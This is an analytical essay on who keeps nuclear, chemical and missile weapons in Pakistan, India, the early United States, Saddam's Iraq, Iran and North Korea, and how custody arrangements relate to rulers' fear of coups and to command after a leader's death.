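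Munir has also created a possible rival, since Raza commands the whole arsenal. As army chief, Munir can deny Raza a second term by not recommending it, but dismissing him early may be harder. Under the draft of the second bill, the chief of defence forces could discharge members of the armed forces, except those who hold office under Article 243 of the constitution, according to ETV Bharat's *Pakistan's National Assembly Passes 2 Bills Related To Military, Nuclear Command Structure* (2026). Raza holds his post under that article. If the final law keeps this exception, Munir would need the prime minister's help to remove him, which would give the civilian government a little influence over a dispute between the two generals.

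### India's divided custody

India long divided custody of its nuclear weapons in a way that would suit a ruler afraid of his generals. In 2001 Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, described a system with three custodians. The Department of Atomic Energy, a civilian agency that answers to the prime minister, kept the nuclear cores. The defence ministry's research organisation, staffed largely by civilian scientists, kept the rest of each warhead. The armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. Nobody could assemble a weapon unless all three cooperated.

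But India's army has never tried to seize power, and the arrangement has a simpler origin. Scientists built the bomb in secret for a handful of political leaders, with the armed forces largely excluded, and the scientists kept custody of the weapons. If Admiral Prakash is right that politicians wanted to limit the armed forces' power, they also had a motive to leave the weapons with the scientists, though a weaker one than fear of a coup.

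India probably still divides custody of its aircraft bombs and older land-based missiles, although the government publishes almost nothing about it. Newer missiles in sealed canisters make this harder. The canister protects the missile and lets a crew fire it quickly, but the crew loses much of that speed if scientists have to open the canister and insert a core. SIPRI's researchers wrote in 2025 that India might be able to keep warheads on these missiles in peacetime. It might also keep civilian specialists with the missiles, or leave the canisters unarmed until a crisis, but no public evidence shows which it does.

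Military custody is harder to doubt on submarines. India announced in 2018 that its first missile submarine, the *Arihant*, had completed a deterrence patrol. If it carried live warheads, the crew had complete weapons on board and civilian scientists could not withhold the cores; otherwise, the patrol deterred less than the government claimed. Indian officials' assurance that codes and procedures keep civilians in control therefore matters most at sea. India has become more worried about a Chinese or Pakistani attack on its weapons, while its fear of its own generals has not changed.

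### Who should hold the American bombs?

On 13 July 1945 an American general signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first nuclear test device, formally transferring it from the scientists at Los Alamos to the army. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly secret document and the main source for this account, calls it the first transfer of its kind. A year later Congress gave custody to civilians through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, to develop, make and keep the weapons. Congress rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers help run the commission, but the act allowed the president to transfer weapons to the armed forces when he chose.

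In April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Truman that the United States had about thirteen bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent teams to assemble them.

The armed forces wanted the weapons from the start, and their arguments were mostly practical. General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee that linked the forces to the commission, wrote in November 1947 that they could be ready at all times only if they had "actual custody of the completed weapons". Others added that men who would use a bomb in battle needed to handle, assemble and repair it beforehand. General Kenneth Nichols made the military case most fully in a memorandum he drafted in 1948. He argued that command should run in one line from the president to the fighting units, because a task with "two masters" could fail through confusion even if nobody was disloyal. Planners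 also needed to know exactly where the weapons were and what condition they were in.

The commission answered with technical arguments. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Skilled civilians who inspected the bombs would also find ways to improve them, so custody and research belonged together. Lilienthal doubted that instant access would help the armed forces, because they had no experience storing or maintaining the weapons.

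During the debate over the 1946 act, supporters of civilian control had argued more broadly that it would attract scientists and reassure other countries, and that civilians directly responsible to the president should hold so powerful a weapon. Some doubted the generals' judgement, fearing that officers trained in an authoritarian system would not be responsive enough to the public. The history records no arguments from these years about the danger of a coup.

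The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 intensified the dispute. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the stockpile to the armed forces. Truman refused and said publicly three days later that custody was a "proper function of the civil authorities". In his written reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. Forrestal understood that Truman might reconsider after the November election. Meanwhile, the armed forces and the commission rehearsed an emergency handover.

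By then the dispute was partly about legal responsibility, because soldiers were doing more and more of the physical work. At a permanent storage site called Baker, the commission had eleven people and the armed forces had about 500. The soldiers inspected, maintained and guarded the weapons under the commission's supervision. The commission's custody depended on some 200 armed guards obeying its eleven officials, so the arrangement would have been of little use to a ruler who feared a coup.

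The Korean War further weakened the commission's control over the weapons. After fighting began in 1950, Truman let the armed forces store bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out. Storing the other parts abroad saved scarce transport aircraft and shortened the time to a first strike. The arrangement resembled India's later division between cores and the rest of the weapon. In April 1951 Truman also gave the air force a small number of complete weapons. Lilienthal's successor, Gordon Dean, learned indirectly of the request for them and found that Truman had already decided.

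The Defense Department gained full custody of the weapons at its own dispersed sites in 1959 and of the rest of the stockpile in 1966–67. The transfer took about two decades, and the main reasons for it were larger stockpiles, overseas bases and the need to respond quickly.

Separate custody was also used where a coup could hardly have been the concern. In the 1960s, state National Guard units operated more than half the active air-defence missile sites in the continental United States, some of them with nuclear warheads. Guardsmen could not legally have custody of the warheads because they were not Defense Department employees, so a small federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed the warhead.

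The Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman without going through the Defense Department, although he had no fear of a coup. In an autocracy, a similar chain of command is therefore a useful sign of coup-proofing only alongside evidence of the motive, such as a purge, a recent plot or a ruler's recorded distrust of his officers. Pakistan has a long record of coups but no custodian outside the army, so the lack of one does not show that a country faces little risk of a coup. Civilian politicians there had the most to fear from the army but were too weak to take the warheads away from it. When the generals ruled, they had little reason to give the warheads to anyone else.

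## Iraq and Iran: strategic weapons in the hands of the regime's own guards

A ruler who distrusts his army can also protect himself by giving the weapons, and sometimes the launchers, to a force whose members he has picked for their loyalty, without separating warheads from missiles. The weapons can then be ready sooner, but nobody outside that force can refuse to hand one over. Saddam Hussein's Iraq gave some of its chemical weapons to such a force, and Iran has done the same with its long-range missiles. The Iraqi evidence concerns chemical and biological weapons, while the Iranian evidence concerns only missiles.

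### Saddam's security service and its rivals

Saddam created the Special Security Organization (SSO) soon after he became president in 1979. Its job was to find threats to him, and it grew to more than 5,500 people. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that looked for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion and published its findings in 2004.

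The Iraq Survey Group's *Iraq's Security Services* describes four rings of protection. Bodyguards stayed closest to Saddam. From the late 1980s they took no orders from the SSO, although the SSO chose and watched them. The SSO's own men controlled the inside of the palaces. The Special Republican Guard held the gates and the perimeter, and its commander could not enter presidential grounds without permission. The Republican Guard, a much larger elite army, formed the outer ring, and Saddam kept it away from Baghdad so that it could not join a coup.

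The SSO placed security officers in Republican Guard units down to battalion level, and these officers did not answer to the units' commanders. Before 1991 they mainly looked for enemy spies, and afterwards they watched the commanders. Under Saddam's son Qusay, who supervised the Republican Guard from 1995, a general needed written permission to move equipment, even for repair.

Saddam also had the security services watch one another, as Iraq had done since 1973, when its only security chief nearly overthrew the regime. The SSO knew about the main intelligence service's operations, but not vice versa. An SSO branch spied on the SSO's own staff, and its last head, a cousin of Qusay, had almost constant access to Saddam. When the SSO tried to borrow vehicles from the Special Republican Guard, its commander refused to release even one without a written order from another office.

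These checks were weakest at the top. Husayn Kamil married Saddam's eldest daughter in 1983 and ran the SSO, the secret police, from about that year until 1989. By 1987 he also oversaw the state's military industry, which made the chemical weapons, and the Republican Guard, the elite troops who might fire them. The Iraq Survey Group's *Realizing Saddam's Veiled WMD Intent* describes this as an unprecedented level of trust in one person, and Kamil as very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq by 1990.

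### Unmarked shells

The clearest account of custody by the Special Security Organization (SSO) concerns battlefield weapons. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad*, Iraqi doctrine in earlier wars was for the SSO to deliver unmarked chemical munitions to the Republican Guard, which fired them at a place that an SSO officer chose. The investigators believe Republican Guard commanders did not know beforehand what the SSO intended.

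Iraq's system was stricter than anything in the Soviet Union or China. Russia's 12th Main Directorate hands a warhead to a missile brigade and has no say in where it goes, whereas the SSO kept control of the weapon until the gunners fired it and chose the target. A Republican Guard officer planning a coup would have had guns but no chemical shells, and he might not have recognised one if he had found it. The SSO, in turn, needed the Republican Guard's artillery to fire the shells it held. From 1987, however, both organisations answered to Saddam's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil, so the arrangement protected Saddam from a disloyal battalion or division commander but not from Kamil.

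The evidence for this doctrine is reasonable but thin. It is described in a short, unattributed passage of an annex about 2003. One witness supports it indirectly, saying that SSO staff did not deliver ammunition in 2003 as they had during the war with Iran. The investigators relied heavily on former officials in detention, who often played down their own part and blamed people who were dead or abroad. Captured documents confirmed some of what the detainees said, but the annex cites none for this doctrine.

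The doctrine also covered only part of the arsenal, and the SSO's secrecy about shells cannot have extended to every chemical weapon Iraq used. Iraq's air force dropped large numbers of chemical bombs during the war with Iran. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, UN inspectors later found a document at air force headquarters showing that Iraq had overstated how many. Pilots and their commanders must therefore have handled chemical weapons regularly, and the air force kept its own records of them.

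Iraq used chemical weapons effectively despite this secrecy, and Saddam concluded from the war with Iran that he had needed them to defeat massed infantry attacks. But the secrecy probably made them harder to use well. A commander who does not know that his guns are about to fire gas cannot time an advance to follow it or tell nearby troops to put on their masks.

The drawbacks of secret custody were clearer in 2003. Many Iraqi generals believed there was a secret plan to use chemical weapons, although none could describe it. The defence minister, Sultan Hashim Ahmad, told interrogators that a separate, closed group would have discussed any such plan. Saddam's announcement in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons shocked many people. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. Some generals may therefore have been counting on chemical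 weapons as a last line of defence more than a decade after they were destroyed, and secret custody left them no way to check.

### Who had the missile warheads in 1991

Iraq's main long-range missile was the al-Husayn, a Soviet Scud that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. The Iraq Survey Group reports that before the 1991 war, two military-industry organisations dispersed the missile's chemical and biological warheads, together with aircraft bombs, in cooperation with the air force and the Surface-to-Surface Missile Command. These organisations were the Al Muthanna State Establishment, the centre of the chemical weapons programme, and the Technical Research Center, which worked on biological weapons.

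The Survey Group does not mention the SSO in this account, perhaps because the SSO had no part in it, but the investigators also admit that they know little about its leadership between 1989 and 1991. During the war its nominal head was a cousin of Saddam whom they call a figurehead, and his deputy, Qusay, actually ran it. The SSO also had an older connection to the weapons through the Technical Research Center, which began as a technical branch of the security services and which Husayn Kamil controlled directly as head of the SSO. He kept most of his power over the weapons when he left the SSO for the military industry.

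In 1991, the people who made Iraq's warheads and the crews who would fire them probably shared custody. That is closer to the early Soviet system, in which the atomic industry kept the bombs, than to the usual account of KGB custody. Iraq's shells of the 1980s are a fairly safe example of secret-police custody, but its 1991 warheads are not.

There is much stronger evidence that the weapons were ready. In October 1995 Rolf Ekeus reported that Iraq had deployed biological weapons, including long-range missile warheads, and prepared them for use. Ekeus headed UNSCOM, the inspection commission that the UN Security Council set up in April 1991 to remove Iraq's banned weapons. His report, summarised in *Information on biological weapons programme reported hidden*, drew on information that Iraq had only recently released. Iraq also hid 20 chemical warheads for the al-Husayn missile from UNSCOM,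 and probably destroyed them in the summer of 1991. The Iraq Survey Group's account of what happened to the hidden weapons relies heavily on one Iraqi scientist, Mahmud Firaj Bilal, which the group describes as a weakness in its analysis.

### Saddam's advance orders

In April 1990 Saddam told visiting American senators that he had ordered the commanders of his air and rocket bases to strike Israel with chemical weapons, without waiting for further orders, if it hit Iraq with an atomic bomb. He explained that Israel might attack while Iraq's leaders were meeting in Baghdad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Said to Have Standing Orders for Attack on Israel*.

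After the war, Iraq admitted to inspectors that it had moved missiles with filled warheads to the south and west of the country, according to a Washington Institute summary of a talk on the inspectors' findings. Saddam meant to fire them at Israel or Saudi Arabia if anyone attacked Baghdad with a weapon of mass destruction. Some officials claimed that he had authorized field commanders in advance to launch the missiles, so that they could retaliate if he was dead or could not reach them.

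Saddam probably gave some form of advance order, though how much discretion it left the commanders is uncertain. He and his officials described it years apart, yet their accounts agree, and Iraq had put the warheads where commanders would have needed them to carry out such an order. Both had reasons to make the claim even if it was untrue. An advance order deters an enemy even if it is a bluff, and Saddam announced his to foreign politicians while state media repeated it. After the war, Iraqi officials could use the story to present the weapons as purely defensive.

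It is surprising that Saddam loosened his control over chemical warheads, because he kept even his best troops away from his own capital. He was more afraid of losing the ability to retaliate than of what a rocket officer might do with a warhead. His choice made some sense, because the missile units were in the desert, far from anything a plotter would need to seize. It suggests that even a ruler unusually afraid of coups will loosen his control when he thinks an enemy might kill him first.

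### Did the crews obey?

Iraq fired dozens of long-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January and February 1991, all with conventional warheads. According to The National Interest's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, which describes captured Iraqi recordings, Saddam agreed to put chemical warheads on some missiles "only in case we are obliged and there is a great necessity". No crew fired a chemical warhead on its own initiative, even though American aircraft hunted the launchers throughout the war. That is fairly good evidence that Saddam's control held. It is not much evidence of whether the crews would have retaliated after a nuclear attack on Baghdad, which never happened.

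Reports of orders for troops at the front are harder to assess. The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* cites a report of 27 January 1991 that Saddam had ordered chemical attacks to begin, but notes that the attacks American analysts expected did not take place. *Iraq’s Use of CW in Gulf War* (1997) cites a British signals officer who said he heard Iraqi commanders authorise front-line troops to use chemical weapons if coalition forces crossed the border. The article argues that Iraq used some, which remains contested. If the officer was right and Iraq used few or no chemical weapons, many units must have ignored the permission or been unable to act on it.

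The Iraq Survey Group cites reports of another order from Saddam, to use chemical weapons if coalition forces crossed a line running west from the city of Amara. The main coalition ground forces stopped south of that line, so not using the weapons would have been consistent with his order.

Historians still disagree about why Saddam held back. David Palkki, who worked on the captured records, told a Washington Institute audience that the most widely accepted explanation was an American threat of nuclear retaliation. Other explanations are that Saddam feared the coalition would go on to overthrow him, or that technical problems and American air power made an attack impractical. Palkki argued that the records do not fully support any of these. The answer matters for custody because the crews' restraint is a weak test of their obedience if the warheads would not have worked.

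### Hiding weapons from inspectors

The SSO's role after the war is better documented than its role during the war. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Husayn Kamil and Qusay then used the SSO and the Special Republican Guard to hide documents, missile-making equipment and machinery for enriching uranium. SSO officers carried their instructions to the guards' units, and many witnesses described loading material onto trucks and storing it at the guards' bases.

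The SSO's work in these years does not show that it held the warheads during the war. Its task was to keep evidence from foreign inspectors, whereas custody against a coup would have required keeping weapons from Iraqi soldiers. The Iraq Survey Group also reports that the Surface-to-Surface Missile Command hid the undeclared missiles, launchers and warheads. If so, the missile troops still had the warheads after the war.

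The Washington Institute also repeated intelligence that SSO officers were hiding all the parts of three nuclear weapons except the cores. UNSCOM had not been able to check the claim, and searchers found no such weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Husayn Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. His flight caught the regime unprepared, and the evidence of banned weapons work that emerged afterward badly damaged Iraq's case for lifting sanctions. He returned in February 1996, apparently after Saddam promised him a pardon, and members of his own family killed him within days. Saddam had made him powerful because he was a relative, but a quarrel with another relative, Saddam's elder son Uday, helped drive him out. He harmed the regime by leaving with what he knew about the weapons, and never tried to seize them.

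By 2003 engineers had replaced the secret police in the parts of the system that still worked. One of Saddam's scientific advisers told the Iraq Survey Group that technicians from the military industry aimed and launched Iraq's newest missiles, which were prototypes that often broke down. The army only passed on the targets, and field commanders had no say in them. Another report describes Uday asking for chemical agents that March. According to that report, the chemist who had run Iraq's nerve agent programme stalled for two weeks before replying that Iraq could not make any. The intelligence officer who supposedly passed on the request later denied it.

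### Why the Revolutionary Guard got Iran's missiles

After overthrowing the Shah in 1979, Iran's revolutionaries purged the army that had served him and set up several new security bodies so that they would not depend on any single one (News.gr, a Greek news site, March 2026). The most important was the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose task was to protect the clerical government. AP's *What to know about Iran's Revolutionary Guard* (2026) reports that the Guard later gained a place in the constitution and grew much more powerful during the 1980–1988 war with Iraq.

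Iran had no ballistic missiles when the Iran-Iraq War began, while Iraq could hit Iranian cities with its Scuds. Iran obtained Scuds from Libya in the mid-1980s, and later from North Korea, and gave them to the Revolutionary Guard. The regular army may have resented this, but it lost no weapons it already had. In 1988 Iraq's new al-Husayn missiles reached Tehran. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Saddam believed these strikes had finally forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. Iran's leaders had good reason to reach a similar conclusion about the value of missiles, and the Guard already operated Iran's.

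Distrust of the old army probably influenced the decision to give the missiles to the Guard. The Guard's existence is strong evidence of that distrust, since the new government would hardly have built a second army if it had trusted the first. Its control of the missiles is weaker evidence, because there were other reasons to choose the Guard. No other Iranian force knew how to operate a Scud, and the Guard was expanding quickly, was willing to learn, and had close ties to other revolutionary governments that might sell weapons to Iran.

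Iran's Revolutionary Guard answers only to the supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state, so the elected president cannot order a missile launch. The missile units belong to the Guard's aerospace force, whose commander reports to the head of the Guard. The Soviet and Chinese systems are designed to keep warheads away from missile crews. Iran's missile crews are part of the ruler's protection against the regular army, so no one outside the Guard controls their access to their weapons.

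When the war ended in 1988, the Guard faced possible disbandment. Ali Khamenei, who became supreme leader the following year, let it go into business instead. AP reports that its companies now build roads, run ports and telecommunications networks, and offer laser eye surgery. These businesses gave the Guard interests of its own and income from outside the state budget.

### The missile force at war, June 2025 and 2026

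Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. AP reports that strikes on the first day killed top Guard generals and threw the force into disarray, and that Israel also destroyed missile sites, launchers and air defences that the Guard operated. The dead included the heads of the Guard and its aerospace force, who were at the top of the missile chain of command.

The Guard nevertheless started firing that evening and continued until the ceasefire twelve days later. By most counts it launched more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israel claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers, a figure that is hard to check, but the rate of fire fell sharply after the first days. The missile force could not protect itself and lost its commanders and much of its equipment, but it could still retaliate.

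Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported in March 2026 that before the United States and Israel attacked again, the Guard had given field officers power to make decisions because it feared losing its leaders. Reza Talaeinik, a deputy defence minister and member of the Guard, said that every commander had named successors down to three ranks below him. Iraq's generals, by contrast, had needed Qusay's signature to move a tank. Kasra Aarabi, who studies the Guard for United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group hostile to the Iranian government, traces the Guard's policy to 2003. He says it saw how quickly the Iraqi forces collapsed and spent twenty years preparing each province to fight alone.

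On 28 February 2026 the attack killed Ali Khamenei and the new head of the Guard, Mohammad Pakpour. The Guard kept firing missiles and drones across the Middle East. The preparations worked in the sense that the force could still fight, but they also allowed middle-ranking officers to attack neighbouring countries. Within days Iran was accused of striking Turkey, a member of NATO. Iran denied it, but its leaders were poorly placed to find out quickly whether a local officer had acted on his own or the accusation was false.

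The war also exposed a flaw in having the Guard answer to a single person. For some days after Khamenei's death, Iran had no permanent supreme leader, but officers with authority to fire missiles kept firing them. If those officers had also had nuclear warheads, no custodian outside the Guard could have told them to wait for a new leader.

The United States and Iran now make competing claims about the condition of the missile force. In November 2026 President Trump called Iran "effectively finished militarily". Hours later Iranian state television showed the chief of staff of the armed forces, Ali Abdollahi, inspecting one of the Guard's underground missile bases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards Unveil Underground ‘Missile City’* (2026). *IRGC* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV, relayed the Guard's claim that its missiles were becoming more accurate and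 more destructive. Footage of one tunnel proves that the Guard still has missiles, but not how many it could launch under attack.

### Has the Guard become stronger than the leader?

Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father, Ali Khamenei, in March 2026. He already had close ties to the Guard and was popular with its younger hardline officers, according to Prothom Alo. Six people with knowledge of the Guard said it now had a part in every major decision. In June, Gândul's *Cum va arăta structura politică post-conflict a Iranului?* reported an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, that described the Guard as the arbiter of many strategic decisions and Mojtaba's role as less than absolute. According to the analysis, three men practically ran the government day to day: Ahmad Vahidi, the Guard's new commander; Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, head of the national security council;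 and Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, speaker of parliament. All three had made their careers in the Guard.

Later accounts attribute more power to the leader. Sleiman (2026), in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, reports that Mojtaba strengthened a new group of hardliners by appointing new top military leaders in early August. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argues that Mojtaba is consolidating power and that Mohsen Rezaei's rise shows hardliners closer to the new leader gaining influence. But Rezaei commanded the Guard for most of the war with Iraq, when it received its first missiles. Stephen, in *Iran’s quiet power shift*, finds the security establishment gaining influence over both the leadership and the economy.

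These views can be reconciled. A new leader who owes much to the Guard can strengthen his position by choosing among its factions, and the Guard as a whole still gains. The Guard is very probably the strongest institution in Iran now, but it is less clear that it could overrule the leader if he insisted. In early November it announced that it had lifted a 2,000-kilometre limit on the range of its missiles. The leader may have made that decision, or the Guard may have made it alone. A clearer test would be whether Mojtaba can dismiss a Guard commander who wants to stay and has his officers' support. Xi Jinping has repeatedly dismissed military commanders in this position in China.

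The Guard reached this position without a coup. It was the government's main protection against protests and the regular army, and in 2026 against foreign attack, and it gained power each time the government needed it. Saddam had several services and his own relatives keep his guards in check. In Iran, the supreme leader largely did this himself until an airstrike killed him.

If Iran built nuclear warheads, its leader would have to decide whether the Guard's missile crews should also keep them. A special unit within the Guard could hold them instead, but it would answer to the same commander as the missile crews. The regular army would have good reason to refuse the Guard's demands, but the leadership has not trusted it with strategic missiles in forty years. The civilian atomic agency, which runs the enrichment programme, is another possible custodian, but it has no troops of its own and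 could not keep the warheads from the Guard.

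## North Korea: one man's authority over nuclear use

North Korea has announced who may order a nuclear strike, but not who keeps the warheads. By law the decision belongs to Kim Jong Un alone. This protects him from his own officers, but it also gives an enemy a reason to kill him first, in the hope that nobody else could order a reply. Kim needs his enemies to believe his forces, like Iran's Revolutionary Guard, would keep firing after their leader's death, but he has shown little trust in his generals.

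### The law of September 2022

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, adopted a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022 to replace one from 2013. KCNA published the official English version, *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), the next day. The third of the law's eleven articles deals with command.

Its first clause, as quoted by TASS, puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs and gives him "all decisive powers" over the weapons. Kim holds that title as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top state body. The 2013 law had given the final decision to the supreme commander of the army. Kim holds that post too, so he still makes the final decision.

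Analysts disagree about why the title changed. Lee Sangkyu, of a South Korean defence research institute, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the change moves the decision from the military to the national level, where leaders also weigh political consequences. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38 North, an American website about North Korea, suggests that the change may reflect relations between Kim and the army. If so, it was a small step to guard against a coup, but a new title is weak evidence of that because Kim remains supreme commander.

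The second clause sets up a "state nuclear forces command organization", whose members Kim appoints, to help him from the decision to the launch. Lee guesses that it includes senior party officials and military commanders, and that its staff would send the unlocking codes to the launch units. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, Jun Bong-geun, a professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, expects its role to be "very nominal". Jun is probably right about the decision, but if the staff do send the codes, they could hold up an order even though they have no right to refuse it.

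Under the third clause, if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan the leadership decided in advance.

Article 4 requires the forces to carry out an order at once, and Article 6 sets out when Kim may give one. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions:

1. An attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction has happened or is imminent.
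2. A nuclear or conventional attack on the leadership or the nuclear command body has happened or is imminent.
3. A lethal attack on important strategic targets has happened or is imminent.
4. Nuclear use is unavoidable to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative.
5. A catastrophic crisis threatens the state's existence or the people's safety.

Jun thinks the fifth condition is broad enough to cover a crisis that begins inside North Korea, in which Kim might use nuclear weapons to save his government. A ruler would gain little from using them against a coup, because the fighting would be in his own capital.

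Article 7 requires the forces to be ready to carry out a launch order "in any conditions and circumstances". Jun points out that this would mean a higher alert level than most small and medium nuclear states keep. Article 8 calls for safe storage of the weapons but does not name the organisation responsible.

### Protecting Kim from his officers and his enemies

The 38 North article from 2022 draws on Smith and Bernstein's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), which they finished a few weeks before the law passed. It describes five ways Kim could arrange for retaliation in case he can no longer give orders.

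| Model | What happens if Kim is cut off | Main danger for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Crews carry out an order he prepared earlier | An enemy may think that killing him would disable the force |
| Devolution | A named successor takes over | The successor becomes a rival, or decides not to retaliate |
| Delegation | Officers choose how to carry out an order he has already given | He gives the order too late, or too early |
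| Pre-delegation | Officers may fire if they lose contact with him | Officers launch by mistake or on poor information |
| Hybrid | A few elite units may fire short-range weapons | He has to trust those units |

Three of the five models depend on officers' judgement, and 38 North notes that Kim Jong Un has replaced his senior military leaders far more often than his father or grandfather did. Naming a successor is no safer for him. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is closest to the automatic model, which gives nobody but Kim the right to decide.

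Even the automatic model needs people to carry out the launch. Lee compares the clause to Perimeter, a Soviet system that could launch a special missile to send firing orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. He thinks North Korea will try to build something similar in the long term, but says its early warning is weak. 38 North expects people to be involved, probably carrying out a prepared order to launch from chosen sites at chosen targets. Kim would then have to trust many missile officers to obey him after his death.

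Separate custody makes the problem harder. 38 North suggests that under the automatic model Kim could keep warheads and missiles apart, under separate chains of command. In a crisis he would order the warheads fitted and the missiles dispersed, and the crews would wait. But if a surprise attack killed him before he gave that order, the crews would have a prepared launch order and no warheads. To avoid this he would have to keep some missiles armed in peacetime, which would give their crews the warheads that separate custody is supposed to keep from them.

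The clause could also make a coup more dangerous. Plotters in Pyongyang would want to cut Kim's communications, as the Moscow plotters cut Gorbachev's in 1991. Missile crews who lost contact with the capital might conclude that a foreign attack had begun. Since the clause applies only to attacks by hostile forces, a careful commander would wait for confirmation, but he might not know whom to ask.

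### Exercises, launchers and a new constitution

In September 2023 the assembly wrote the policy of building up nuclear forces into the constitution. Kim said this made the policy permanent, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The 2023 text made him commander of all the armed forces but did not specifically mention command of the nuclear forces.

The government has also publicised rehearsals. In October 2022 state media reported a missile drill in which units practised taking warheads out of storage and transporting them. The following March state media named a nuclear weapons management system, "nuclear trigger", and in April 2024 they reported that crews of 600-millimetre rocket launchers had practised a nuclear counterattack under it. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that simulated strikes on South Korean airbases, ports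 and command posts have become normal, and that they show advanced skill in authenticating orders and handling nuclear material. This may overstate the skill involved, because most of what outsiders know about the drills comes from the government that staged them. The reports are good evidence that Kim wants his artillery crews to practise nuclear missions, but much weaker evidence that the command system would work under attack.

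Han puts North Korea's arsenal at 60 to 100 nuclear weapons as of July 2026, with enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. The number of launchers is also growing. North Korea displayed 50 new nuclear-capable 600-millimetre launchers in February 2026, and Kelly, a North Korea specialist at Pusan National University, analysed the command dilemma they create. Short-range launchers near the border are useful early in a war, so Kim would probably have to send out their warheads before it started and trust many more officers with them.

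In March 2026 the assembly adopted a constitution whose Article 89 gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission and allows him to delegate authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. South Korea released a text in May, and North Korea put its own online in November, according to Reddy (2026), *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) points out that the assembly can no longer remove the chairman, though it was unlikely to do so anyway.

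Sources disagree about how much the delegation clause changes. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. The *Quick Take* judges that it only makes an old plan public, since delegated authority was already in the 2022 law. But 38 North's earlier article found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass on launch authority, and Lee called such a reading excessive. If 38 North and Lee are right, the clause is new on paper. Its practical effect depends on Kim, and the Institute for the Study of War says his willingness to delegate is unclear.

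Some news reports in May claimed that the new constitution required an automatic strike if an enemy killed Kim. The sentence in Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response* comes from Article 3 of the nuclear law, not the constitution, and is nearly identical to the 2022 wording. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* links the constitutional changes to two American operations, the capture of the Venezuelan president in January 2026 and the attack that killed Ali Khamenei in February. The timing fits, since the assembly met about three weeks after Khamenei's death. But 38 North thinks the text released in May combines revisions from several years, so the delegation clause may be older than either operation.

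### A threat to protect the leader

The automatic-strike clause may be mainly a threat. South Korea has two plans, Kill Chain and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, for precision strikes on North Korea's launchers and leaders. Lee reads the clause as an attempt to deter the second plan. Kim referred to Kill Chain when the law passed. A secret order could not deter an attack, so on this view it makes sense that North Korea published the clause in English. Saddam Hussein similarly told visiting senators about his own advance orders.

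Kim gives up very little by making this threat. It can deter an attacker who only believes that someone might fire, so Kim does not have to build a Perimeter system or give an officer any discretion. The wording is also vague about what counts as danger to the command system and who decides that it exists, which is useful in a warning but would be a serious defect in real instructions.

The clause may need to be more than a threat, because an empty threat could fail when it matters most. 38 North warns that if enemies doubt the arrangement would survive a war, it will do little to deter an attack on Kim. He would then feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea in Seoul, expects the generals to obey an order to retaliate because they see any foreign attack as a threat to their own existence, according to Financial Express. Other officers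 might decide that a nuclear launch would guarantee their deaths and that surrender would not. Nobody can test in advance whether officers would obey, and Kim shares his enemies' doubt about them.

The clause was probably written to deter, but the threat could still be real. Kim could easily prepare sealed orders for a few missile units, and exercises in moving and firing weapons would be useful whether or not he intended an automatic strike.

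### Who keeps the warheads?

North Korea's published rules cover who can authorize nuclear use, but not who has custody of the warheads. Cheon, in *DPRK's NC3 System*, concluded that outsiders know who gives final approval and which forces operate the missiles, but that many questions remain unanswered. In an October 2022 drill, crews practised fetching warheads, which suggests that at least some are kept in storage in peacetime. State media did not identify who keeps them.

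The Strategic Force, the military branch that operates the longer-range missiles, may hold the warheads. The constant readiness required by law and the automatic strike would both be easier to carry out if the missile troops already had the warheads. But the forces may not be as ready as the law requires. China's Rocket Force has its own warhead base, yet it still stores most warheads away from its missiles.

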